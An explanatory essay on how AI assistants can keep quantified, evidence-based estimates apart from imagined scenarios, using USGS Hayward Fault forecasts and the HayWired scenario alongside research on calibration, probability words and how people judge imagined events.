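# How AI assistants can keep evidence-based estimates and imagined scenarios apart

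## What separates an estimate from a scenario?

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude questions that nobody can settle yet, such as whether a war will end this year or how fast an illness will progress. The assistant may answer with an estimate, which is a quantified claim that rests on stated evidence or a stated method and can be checked later. An estimate about the future is a forecast. The assistant may instead answer with a scenario, which is an imagined course of events that explores what could happen without claiming that it will. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists produce both and have developed rules for marking which is which, but an assistant can present both in the same paragraph and the same tone.

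A resident of Oakland, California, might ask an AI assistant whether the nearby Hayward Fault will produce a big earthquake. The assistant could give an estimate, such as "The US Geological Survey puts the chance of a major earthquake on the Hayward–Rodgers Creek fault system at about 34 percent over the next 30 years." It could also give a scenario, such as "The fault gives way on a weekday afternoon. Within an hour 61 fires are burning across the East Bay, and by nightfall the hospitals have stopped taking patients." ABC News' *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports the probability as 34.3 percent, from a new study by the Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that studies earthquakes. The 61 fires are an invented detail, added to make the story more vivid, and no count or model supports the number.

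An estimate and a scenario are easy to tell apart in separate replies, but hard to tell apart when an assistant combines them in a sentence such as "There is a 34 percent chance of a major earthquake, and 61 fires will break out within the hour." Both figures are specific, and nothing in the sentence shows that the 34 percent is based on fault research while the 61 fires are imagined.

The process a language model uses to produce text does not add the missing mark. The model, the program at the core of an assistant, takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains that the system then draws one token, appends it and starts again. The model learned those probabilities from text that included novels and screenplays as well as newspaper articles.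 The same procedure therefore produces both the 34 percent and the 61 fires, and its probabilities measure how likely a token is to come next, not how likely an earthquake is. An assistant that searches the web can copy a figure from a page, but the reader learns where it came from only if the answer names the page.

Later training can make the problem worse. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so tuning a model to do well on them rewards guessing. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

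Hedges, or wording that weakens a claim, are a poor guide too. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 150 argumentative texts by people with 75 by four language models. The models used wording that sounds hesitant but points to no evidence about twice as often, at 0.114 instances per sentence against just under 0.06 for the human writers. The method allows a language model to do the tagging, and Bakhshi did not formally check its tags against human coders, so the exact ratio deserves some caution.

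Some research finds a distinction inside the model that readers can't see in its answers. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and assert things that science has since rejected. When a prompt alone set up the role, the output changed, but the internal signal that separates true from false statements barely moved. That signal is not reliable, though. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it flipped for questions on the topic of a role-played conversation, although a story explicitly framed as a story had a much weaker effect.

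### Numbers and evidence

Some claims with numbers have evidence behind them and some don't, and the same is true of claims without numbers. You therefore can't tell whether a claim is an estimate or an imagined scenario by checking whether it includes a number.

| | Evidence supports it | No evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| **Carries a number** | "The 30-year chance is 34.3 percent." | "Within an hour 61 fires are burning." |
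| **Carries no number** | "Broken water mains would hold up the fire crews." | "A neighbour with a truck offers to help." |

Outsiders can question the method behind the USGS percentages. In *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043*, Aagaard, Blair and colleagues (2016) trace an earlier figure, 72 percent for the whole Bay region, to data from recent earthquakes, better maps of active faults and a new probability model. A sceptic can ask how good those maps are, but the 61 fires have no data or method behind them to question.

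An unsupported number can still influence a language model. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how far a source's claims swayed six models. Adding impossible statistics to a description of a sound method raised the source's influence by roughly three-quarters as much as adding valid statistics did. An assistant that summarises web pages may therefore present an invented figure as data.

Evidence can also support a scenario, which mainly describes a course of events. USGS and its partners built one called HayWired, about a magnitude 7.0 earthquake on the Hayward Fault. USGS (2018) describes it as scientifically realistic and adds that "it is not a prediction". *The HayWired Earthquake Scenario*, a USGS fact sheet from the same year, describes more fires than the available crews can fight, with blocked roads, dead phones and water shortages slowing the crews further. That account is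 based on models of ground shaking, building damage and water networks.

Such work can include invented details without doing harm. A 2021 sequel on the social consequences, also titled *The HayWired Earthquake Scenario*, includes made-up messages from residents. In one, timestamped 4:24:16 p.m., someone in Livermore offers a truck to anyone who needs help. The message didn't come from a model, and readers are unlikely to think it did, because the fact sheet calls the whole earthquake hypothetical.

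A report can separate an estimate from a scenario in two sentences. USGS's *The HayWired earthquake scenario* (2017) calls its earthquake sequence hypothetical, then in the next sentence gives a 33 percent likelihood of a large Hayward Fault earthquake within three decades and names the working group that calculated it.

Some numbers rest on judgement alone, which places them between numbers drawn from data and invented ones. Someone who knows a field may put the chance of an unprecedented event at 30 percent without a dataset. The Delphi method is a procedure for making such judgements, in which experts give figures separately, see one another's reasoning and revise. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaced the experts with language models, had them predict success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks, and compared the predictions with the observed rates. A judgement of this sort can reasonably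 count as an estimate if the assistant labels it as a judgement, explains how it was reached, and names an outcome that will show whether it was any good. Without that information, "30 percent" is hard to tell from an invented number like the 61 fires.

### Likelihood, confidence and conditions

The 34 percent is a likelihood, meaning how probable the event is. Intelligence analysts use a separate term, analytic confidence, for how good the basis for that figure is. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for US intelligence agencies, base confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement. They also forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

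Two equal likelihoods can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one ferry has run late on 500 of its last 1,000 crossings, and a new ferry has run late on one of its two. Going by their records, each has a 50 percent chance of running late tomorrow. If both then run late three times in a row, the old ferry's rate moves to 503 in 1,003, still about 50 percent, while the new ferry's jumps to four in five.

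A conditional estimate holds only if a stated assumption holds. Most of the figures in HayWired, a USGS earthquake scenario, are conditional estimates. USGS assumed that the earthquake strikes beneath Oakland at 4:18 p.m. on April 18, 2018, and estimated that building damage and ground failure would then kill 800 people. USGS chose the hour, and its calculation of 800 deaths depends on that choice. Climate projections are also conditional. *Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) describes them as predictions under an assumed path of emissions and other influences on the climate.

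Dropping the "if" turns a conditional estimate into a false forecast. To get an unconditional figure, the conditional estimate has to be multiplied by the chance of the condition. As an example with made-up numbers, an earthquake like HayWired's might have a 5 percent chance of happening in 30 years and, if it happens, a 60 percent chance of cutting off a suburb's water for a month. The chance of losing the water in this way would then be 0.05 × 0.6, or 3 percent. Using the 34.3 percent in place of the 5 would be a mistake, because it covers every major earthquake anywhere on the fault system at any hour.

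Many estimates start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. The last 12 major earthquakes on the Hayward Fault came about 150 years apart on average, according to the USGS fact sheet. If every year carries the same 1-in-150 chance, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − (149/150)^30, or about 18 percent. The official estimate of 34.3 percent is higher because it also covers the Rodgers Creek fault and accounts for the strain that has built up since the last major Hayward earthquake in 1868. Similarly, the estimate for the whole Bay region rose from 72 to 74.1 percent because no major earthquake had struck since the 2014 calculation, as Quarnstrom (2026) reports in *A Bay Area Earthquake Drought Has Increased the Probability of a Quake*. A good answer includes the reasons its estimate differs from the base rate.

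### Scoring an estimate

A single outcome can't show that the 34 percent estimate was wrong, whether an earthquake strikes next week or none strikes for thirty years. It takes many forecasts to check whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of 100 events, each given a probability of 0.7, of which about 70 happen.

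The Brier score measures the error in probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives ten events a 70 percent chance each and seven of them happen, each of the seven adds 0.3² = 0.09 and each of the other three adds 0.7² = 0.49, so the score is (0.63 + 1.47) / 10 = 0.21. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. If the forecaster had given all ten events 100 percent, the score would have been 0.30.

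This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but did not identify which seven events would happen. Anyone who knew only the base rate could have matched the 0.21. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, therefore compares their scores with that of a base-rate forecast. In *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study of how new words spread, the event being forecast occurred in 90.2 percent of cases. Always forecasting 0.902 scores 0.088, which looks excellent but takes no skill. The fitted model scored 0.067. The language-model panels in *Scalable Delphi* did fairly well by this standard, scoring about 0.129 where always guessing the base rate would have scored 0.163.

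A poor Brier score can also hide real information about which outcomes are more likely. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) asked models how likely various hypotheses were to find support. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 would rate the supported one as more likely about three times in four. Yet their percentages were inaccurate enough that neither had a significantly better Brier score than a forecaster who always says 50 percent.

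### Why a detailed story is usually improbable

A scenario can't be scored this way because it states no probability. We can still ask how likely it is, but each uncertain step makes the whole story less likely. If the earthquake story has ten steps, each 80 percent likely given that all the earlier ones have happened, every step sounds plausible, but the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. At 90 percent a step, the probability is about 35 percent. For the story to be more likely than not, each step needs a probability above 93 percent.

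Multiplying the 80 percent figures doesn't exaggerate the story's improbability, even though its events are connected, because each figure already assumes the steps before it. Some steps add almost no risk of being wrong. If the power fails across a city, the traffic lights go dark too, so mentioning them barely lowers the story's probability. Steps that could easily have gone another way lower it more. Adding a detail can't make a story more probable, though experiments suggest that it can make the story seem so.

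The 11 percent is the probability of one path to an outcome, and we can infer little from it about the probability of the outcome itself. A major earthquake could happen in the Bay Area in countless ways, with a combined probability of 74 percent over 30 years. The exact earthquake in HayWired, with that epicentre and at that minute of the afternoon, always had a probability close to zero.

### What scenarios are good for

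The USGS scenario imagined a major earthquake in Oakland on April 18, 2018. None occurred, but USGS had no forecast to withdraw, because the scenario was meant to show what such an earthquake would break. According to the 2021 fact sheet, it has since been used in regional planning and in earthquake response exercises, including one at the University of California, San Francisco. It also produced findings that a percentage could not have supplied, such as that power cuts would knock out more telephone equipment than the shaking, which is a reason to spend money on backup power. *Scenario forecasting*, a section of the OTexts forecasting textbook, says that any one scenario may have a low probability and that the benefit lies in early contingency planning.

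Shepherd and colleagues, who write about storylines (accounts of physically consistent events with no prior probability attached), give an example from New York, where studies had simulated how hypothetical storms would flood the subway. The city largely ignored the studies' advice on construction, and a new station costing about $550 million opened in 2009 without substantive flood control and flooded during Hurricane Sandy. But the studies had also shown, without needing to predict Sandy itself, which tunnels would probably fill with water, so the transit agency removed the electrical signal equipment from them before the storm. Most of the subway was running again within a week, where it might otherwise have taken a month.

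Counting the scenarios that show an outcome is misleading, because the count doesn't measure the outcome's probability. The climate scientist Rogelj gives this warning in *How not to interpret the emissions scenarios in the IPCC report*, and compares averaging scenarios to finding the world's most common animal by asking 100 bright children for their favourite. Likewise, if an assistant writes five scenarios for a company and four end in bankruptcy, it has not estimated the chance of bankruptcy at 80 percent.

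## What do readers take from "likely", "could" and "70 percent"?

Suppose an assistant finds good evidence in a company's accounts that the company will fail. It can write that bankruptcy is "likely", that the company "could" go bankrupt, or that the chance of bankruptcy is 70 percent. Since the 1960s, psychologists have asked people how they interpret such phrases. Their experiments suggest that readers take "likely" to mean less certainty than careful writers intend, and "could" to mean more than the word strictly implies.

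### "Likely" and "possible"

The average reading of most probability words differs only modestly between studies, even when they ask different people in different ways. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) combines 20 studies in which students, doctors, science writers and others put numbers on such words, covering 52 expressions. "Always" averaged 98 percent, "certain" 95 percent and "never" 1 percent, so people don't take even these words quite literally.

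Mosteller and Youtz also found a rough rule that adding "very" moves a word about halfway to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70 percent, "very likely" should cover half of the remaining 30 points and mean 85 percent. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which pools human answers from several studies, gives 85.3 percent for "very likely".

"Possible" was an exception, because it meant distinctly different things to different people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, put its range at 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42. With a range that wide, the average is little help to a writer. One reader may take "a recession is possible" to mean that nobody can rule it out, while another may think a recession is probably coming. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models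 also differ most from human averages on this word.

Stable averages can hide disagreement about the other words too. If half of a group reads "likely" as 50 percent and the other half as 90, the average is 70, and another group split the same way will have the same average. An assistant answers one reader at a time and can't know which half that reader belongs to. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everyone else gives a word like "likely" the same meaning they do.

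### What shifts a word's meaning

Ulmer and colleagues review experiments in which people took the same word to mean a higher chance when the event was more common. "There's a chance of snow" probably suggests a higher figure in Oslo than in Rome. A good forecaster has already included the base rate, so readers who adjust for it count it twice.

The severity of an outcome also affects how people interpret these words. When researchers told people that a medical condition was "possible", people judged deafness to be more likely than insomnia, although the two were equally common. Politeness may explain this, since speakers hedge more when the news is bad. A patient who hears a doctor call deafness "possible" may reasonably suspect that the doctor thinks it is more likely than that. The same inference can mislead a reader of an AI answer, because the word may not be there to soften bad news.

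Probability words also draw attention to either the event happening or the event not happening. "There is a chance that the treatment will help" and "It is doubtful that the treatment will help" could both describe a 30 percent chance. The first draws attention to the treatment working and sounds like a reason to try it, while the second draws attention to it failing and sounds like a reason to refuse. Two writers with the same estimate can therefore push a patient towards opposite decisions without writing anything false.

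Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* that people place positive expressions such as "likely" closer to 50 percent than their negatives, such as "unlikely", except for phrases built on the word "chance". A reader who takes "likely" to mean 70 percent will therefore probably take "unlikely" to mean less than 30. An assistant that calls survival "likely" will then leave a gloomier impression than one that calls death "unlikely".

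A vague description of an event also makes its probability harder to interpret. In the experiment by Budescu and colleagues, people interpreted "likely" as a higher probability in a sentence about the "most extreme hot nights" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level, possibly because they disagreed about which nights count as extreme. The two events also differ in other ways, including how bad they are, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Still, defining the event before giving its probability does no harm.

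### "Can" and "could"

Scenarios use many modal verbs, as in "the fault could rupture" or "61 fires could break out". Strictly, "could" means only that the event is possible, whether its probability is 1 percent or 90 percent.

Readers seem to take "can" to mean more than that something is possible. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, found that predictions of what "can" happen describe extreme outcomes, yet people believe those outcomes are probable. This could mislead a buyer. Suppose the batteries in a hundred laptops of one model last between two and six hours, and only one lasts six. "The battery can last six hours" is true, but it describes the best laptop in the hundred. A buyer who expects something close to six hours will almost certainly be disappointed.

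The same pattern may make the risks in warnings sound worse than they are. *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, by Filkukova and Teigen, reports five experiments in which people read statements about what products such as cosmetics and drugs can or will do, then estimated how often those effects occur. People judged side effects that "can" occur as more frequent than the product's intended benefits. A leaflet may use the same "can" for a rash that affects one user in ten and for liver damage that affects one in ten thousand.

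This problem is especially likely with amounts, because a writer can use "could" to give the top of a range without mentioning the rest, as in "Losses could reach $50 million." If the assistant has an estimate, it can write instead that losses will most likely fall between $5 million and $15 million, with about a 2 percent chance of reaching $50 million. (The figures are made up.) If it has no estimate, "could" is accurate, but the reader needs to know that there is no estimate.

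### Putting numbers beside the words

The UN climate panel, the IPCC, defines each of its probability words by a range of percentages, so researchers can compare what readers take from a sentence with what its authors meant. Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers moved a slider to the probability they thought the authors intended. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the panel's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a percentage range next to the probability word in the sentence.

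| Term | What the panel meant | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the sentence, the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and a quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70 percent. Double negatives in some of the sentences probably don't explain the result, because the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. The double negatives arose because the researchers had replaced "likely" with "unlikely" in several sentences to balance the design, which produced claims such as that it was very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent.

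The table of definitions helped only a little. When the researchers asked for the lowest and highest values that the authors could have meant by "very likely", only 6 percent of people with the table gave a range entirely within the panel's, compared with 3 percent of those without it. Defining an assistant's terms on a help page would probably have a similarly modest effect.

Printing the range in the sentence worked better. The share of best guesses outside the panel's definitions fell from 53 to 41 percent, which is still surprisingly high for people who had the right range in front of them. Some of these must be near misses, since a reader who answers 89 percent for "very likely" counts as wrong. Readers also gave narrower estimates when the printed range was narrower. When "very likely" came with a range only five points wide, the typical gap between their lowest and highest values was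 11 points, compared with 23 when they saw the panel's full range.

The volunteers came from one American university community, but the finding holds much more widely. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a follow-up with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the panel's terms as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Adding the range to the sentence brought their readings closer to the definitions and made the words' meanings more alike across languages, which matters for an assistant that answers in dozens of languages.

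Budescu also proposes changing the definitions to fit the way people already use the words. When he and his colleagues built such definitions from American answers and tested them on the Australian and British samples, about 40 percent of readings matched, compared with 26 percent for the panel's definitions. Some of that gain may come simply from widening the panel's narrow ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely", since a wider range includes more answers however people understand the words.

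#### Does the word add anything?

If readers get the meaning from the number, a writer might drop the word. A later experiment tested this with NATO's scale for intelligence reports, where "likely" means 60 to 90 percent and "unlikely" means 10 to 40 percent. About 1,200 adults in Canada and the United States read a forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Some read only the word, some read the word with its range, and some read only the range.

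When readers saw only the word, their median estimate was close to 50 percent for both "likely" and "unlikely", so the typical reader learned almost nothing from the forecast. Readers did much better when they saw the numerical range, and about equally well with or without the word. In a separate test of the US intelligence scale, putting the numbers beside the words also helped, raising agreement with the official meanings from 32 to 66 percent.

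The result for words alone calls for some caution because many people in that group answered 50. About 11 percent gave 50 as their best guess, lowest value and highest value, compared with 0.3 percent in each of the other groups. These people may not usually turn words into numbers. When the researchers left out everyone who answered 50, the median readings of both words moved into NATO's ranges, although the answers were still closer to the middle than those of people who saw only numbers.

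Adding a word to a number can even mislead readers. In a comparison of ways to describe a cancer treatment's side effects, readers who saw "common" together with "up to 1 in 10" overestimated the risk far more than readers who saw only "up to 1 in 10". There is less evidence for dropping words than for adding numbers, and some readers find words more natural. But an assistant that has an estimate should always give the number.

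### False precision and trust

Most writers express probability in words rather than numbers. In a sample of tweets from the US National Weather Service, 99.9 percent of the forecasts that expressed a probability did so in words. Ulmer and colleagues report that speakers generally prefer words, while listeners generally prefer numbers. Speakers do favour numbers in some fields where misunderstandings are dangerous, such as medicine.

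Numbers can suggest more precision than the evidence supports, which is one reason to avoid them. Ulmer and colleagues share this concern, particularly for numbers that come from machines, and add that people who are less comfortable with numbers may misread them. But they note that people treat multiples of five as approximate. "A 65 percent chance" sounds like a rough figure, while "a 52 percent chance" sounds like a measurement. An assistant with only a rough estimate can therefore round it to a multiple of five, or give a range such as 60 to 80 percent.

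Replacing the number with a word makes the message vaguer than the evidence usually is. Budescu and colleagues found that volunteers' lowest and highest plausible meanings of "very likely" were typically 26 percentage points apart when the phrase appeared without numbers and 16 when numbers accompanied it. They recommend matching the width of the range to the quality of the evidence, so one claim might read "likely (66%–85%)" and a better-supported one "likely (80%–90%)".

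Writers also worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a figure, such as an official estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others also read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

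On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 when it stood alone and 4.31 when it came with the range, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Trust fell to 3.51 with the vague sentence, which gave readers less information than the range did. The range had no effect on trust in the people who wrote the report, while the vague sentence lowered it slightly.

The smallest hedges did not have this drawback, but van der Bles and colleagues found that readers did not notice any uncertainty when words such as "estimated" or "about" were the only sign of it. An assistant therefore can't rely on "an estimated 61 fires" to show readers that the number is uncertain.

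Unemployment figures describe the present, and people might react differently to forecasts. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of figure in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first showed 10,519 people in 12 countries an estimate of how many older COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. The estimate was about 17 percent, and some readers also saw a range of 10 to 34 percent. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and a vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. They then showed 2,309 people in the UK either the current daily number of deaths or a projection for the following week. The projection was 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Even this wide range had no significant effect on trust, but the vague sentence again reduced trust in the number.

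Other studies are less reassuring. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that between 25 and 49 percent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 percent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Kerr and colleagues also cite a study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range of future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single number. On average, giving a range seems to reduce trust only slightly, but if an assistant has a very large number of users, many of them will react badly.

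These experiments put a range around a quantity, whereas "a 70 percent chance" describes how likely an event is, so they don't directly show how much stating a probability lowers trust. Lower trust is appropriate when the evidence for a figure is weak. But in a second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, doubling or halving the range made no significant difference to how uncertain readers thought the number was. When an assistant's estimate rests on weak evidence, it should therefore say so in plain words as well as widen the range.

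### How people read hedged AI answers

Readers of AI answers face the same problem, because they often have only the wording to judge by. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers also measured the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, but they didn't show participants those figures.

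On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. When one correct and one incorrect answer were compared at random, participants rated the correct one higher about 59 or 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the correct answer 75 to 78 percent of the time, so it held useful information about which answers to doubt, but very little of that information reached the reader.

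Steyvers and colleagues had the models write long explanations, short explanations, and bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they picked out the correct answers no better with long explanations (54 percent) than with bare statements (57 percent). A scenario also makes an answer longer, so it might raise confidence in the same way, although the experiment tested explanations and not stories.

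People's confidence fell as the wording went from "I am sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am not sure". To simulate an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence, the researchers then kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match. In that subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, however. Most participants had little expertise and went along with the model 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33 percent of cases, and the model would have been right in 39 percent. A well-placed "I am not sure" helped them see when to doubt the answer but didn't help them find a better one. The models in the study, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are old and far less accurate than current ones, but the way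 people respond to "I am sure" has probably changed much less.

Research since then supports the idea that hedges lower confidence in general and help only if they appear in the right places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews work in which hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept AI answers, but no more accurate. It also cites Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that the accuracy people had seen for themselves affected their acceptance more than the confidence the AI expressed. Studies cited in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that confident wording raises trust even in wrong answers.

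The effect can also be small. In an experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high, and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. Explaining why the AI was uncertain did not change their confidence.

More detailed warnings don't necessarily help either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of marking doubt in an AI answer. Marking it word by word made people agree with the AI more often. Marking the whole answer made them less sure of their own conclusions. When the marks applied to relations described in the answer, people clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead of checking. This is a problem because checking can supply the knowledge that participants in the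 Steyvers experiment lacked.

Sources let readers check a claim. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large preregistered experiment, one whose plan the researchers fixed in advance. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but when answers included sources, people relied less on the incorrect ones. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points to research in which citations raised trust even when they provided weak support. A citation helps readers only if the source contains the claim, and opening the source is the surest way to check.

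## Does a story make its events seem more likely, and does a label prevent it?

A reader who asks about the Hayward Fault and gets the story of 61 fires may picture those fires. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that picturing an event tends to make people think it more likely, even when they know it is invented. An assistant could try to prevent this by labelling the passage "scenario, not a forecast", but experiments with warnings and labels have had mixed results.

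### Imagining an event

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought he was more likely to win than the other students did, though imagining a result gave them no evidence about how people would vote.

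In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but the two groups didn't differ in the season record they predicted. Carroll also had some students in both experiments explain the outcome they had imagined. Explaining it made no difference to their predictions, which suggests that imagining the outcome was enough to influence them.

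*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an experiment in which people read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have committed suicide, or might have contributed to the Peace Corps. They came to think the event more likely even though they knew it was hypothetical. In another study, people who had been asked to explain a theory were still more confident in it a week later.

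Carroll's explanation is that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind, and imagining it makes that easier. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991), a review of such experiments, offers a different explanation. To imagine or explain an event, people temporarily assume that it is true and see how well it fits what they know. They look for evidence that fits and neglect the alternatives, and some of this bias remains when they later judge how likely the event is.

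If Koehler is right, any task that makes people treat an event as true should raise their confidence in it. Reading a scenario seems to qualify, since a reader of "The fault gives way on a weekday afternoon" is meant to suppose that the earthquake has begun. But the people in these experiments imagined the events themselves, and someone who skims a ready-made scenario may imagine much less. The experiments therefore give good reason to expect an effect from AI-written scenarios, but little idea of its size.

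### Adding a cause or a detail

In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. The second group gave higher estimates, but the second event can't be more likely than the first, because every flood that fits the second description also fits the first.

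Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known example describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Critics reply that some people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make their answer sensible. This objection is weaker for the flood experiment, because each participant saw only one description and so had no reason to read it as excluding the other.

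The earthquake made the flood easier to believe because it supplied a cause. Each uncertain step added to a scenario makes it less probable, but a step that explains the next one can make the whole story seem more probable.

Readers may also overestimate how likely each step in a story is. On reading "The shaking stops, and then the phones go dead", they may judge how likely the phones are to fail, given the earthquake. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork studied this kind of judgement with word associations in *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*. They showed 30 students 45 pairs of words and asked what percentage of people, on seeing the first word, would say the second as the first word that came to mind. The students' estimates averaged 49.6 percent, while the true average was 9.4 percent, and every student overestimated on average. For pairs with a true figure of about 4 percent, they guessed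 about 62 percent.

Koriat and colleagues think that seeing an outcome draws attention to whatever in the starting condition fits it. In an invented example, someone who sees "bank" next to "river" thinks of riverbanks and forgets that most people would have thought of money. Similarly, a reader of an earthquake scenario who learns that the phones went dead can easily think of reasons for the failure, but nothing prompts them to think of reasons the phones might keep working. Word associations are very different from earthquake scenarios, so there is no good reason to expect readers to overestimate the likelihood of a scenario's steps fivefold.

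### When experts work with scenarios

Even people who know a subject seem to judge events more likely after working through stories about them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Econlib (2006) reports that their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent, although only one of the outcomes could happen.

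In a made-up example, an expert gives Canada an 80 percent chance of staying together and a 20 percent chance of breaking up. The expert then imagines four detailed ways it could break up, finds each fairly plausible and gives each 15 percent. These add up to a 60 percent chance of a break-up, but the expert has had no reason to reconsider the 80 percent, so the total is now 140 percent.

The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that never happened. It most affected specialists in the topic who were "foxes", Tetlock's term for open-minded thinkers. Foxes generally forecast better than people who apply one big theory to everything, but here their knowledge and openness probably helped them find a plausible path to almost any outcome.

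Companies have used scenario planning for decades, partly to make managers less sure of a single future, but few experiments have tested whether it works. Phadnis et al. (2017) found only three that examined its influence on managerial judgement, all with students. Two of these examined confidence and reached conflicting conclusions.

Scenarios did somewhat better in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to no training or to a course of about 45 minutes on either scenarios or probability. The scenario course taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. The probability course taught them to start from comparable past cases, average the estimates of polls, models and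 experts, and watch for overconfidence.

In the tournament's first year, people with scenario training forecast more accurately than people with no training, and people with probability training were the most accurate. The tournament's version of the Brier score adds up the errors for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.5. For forecasts made in a question's first week, people who worked alone averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle two weeks, the averages were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.36. These differences are small but respectable for 45 minutes of training.

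This result doesn't contradict Tetlock's. The scenario course warned people against incoherent scenarios, against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that total more than 100 percent, the mistake his experts made. It may have helped because of those warnings rather than the imagining. The experiment tested the course as a whole, so it can't show which part helped.

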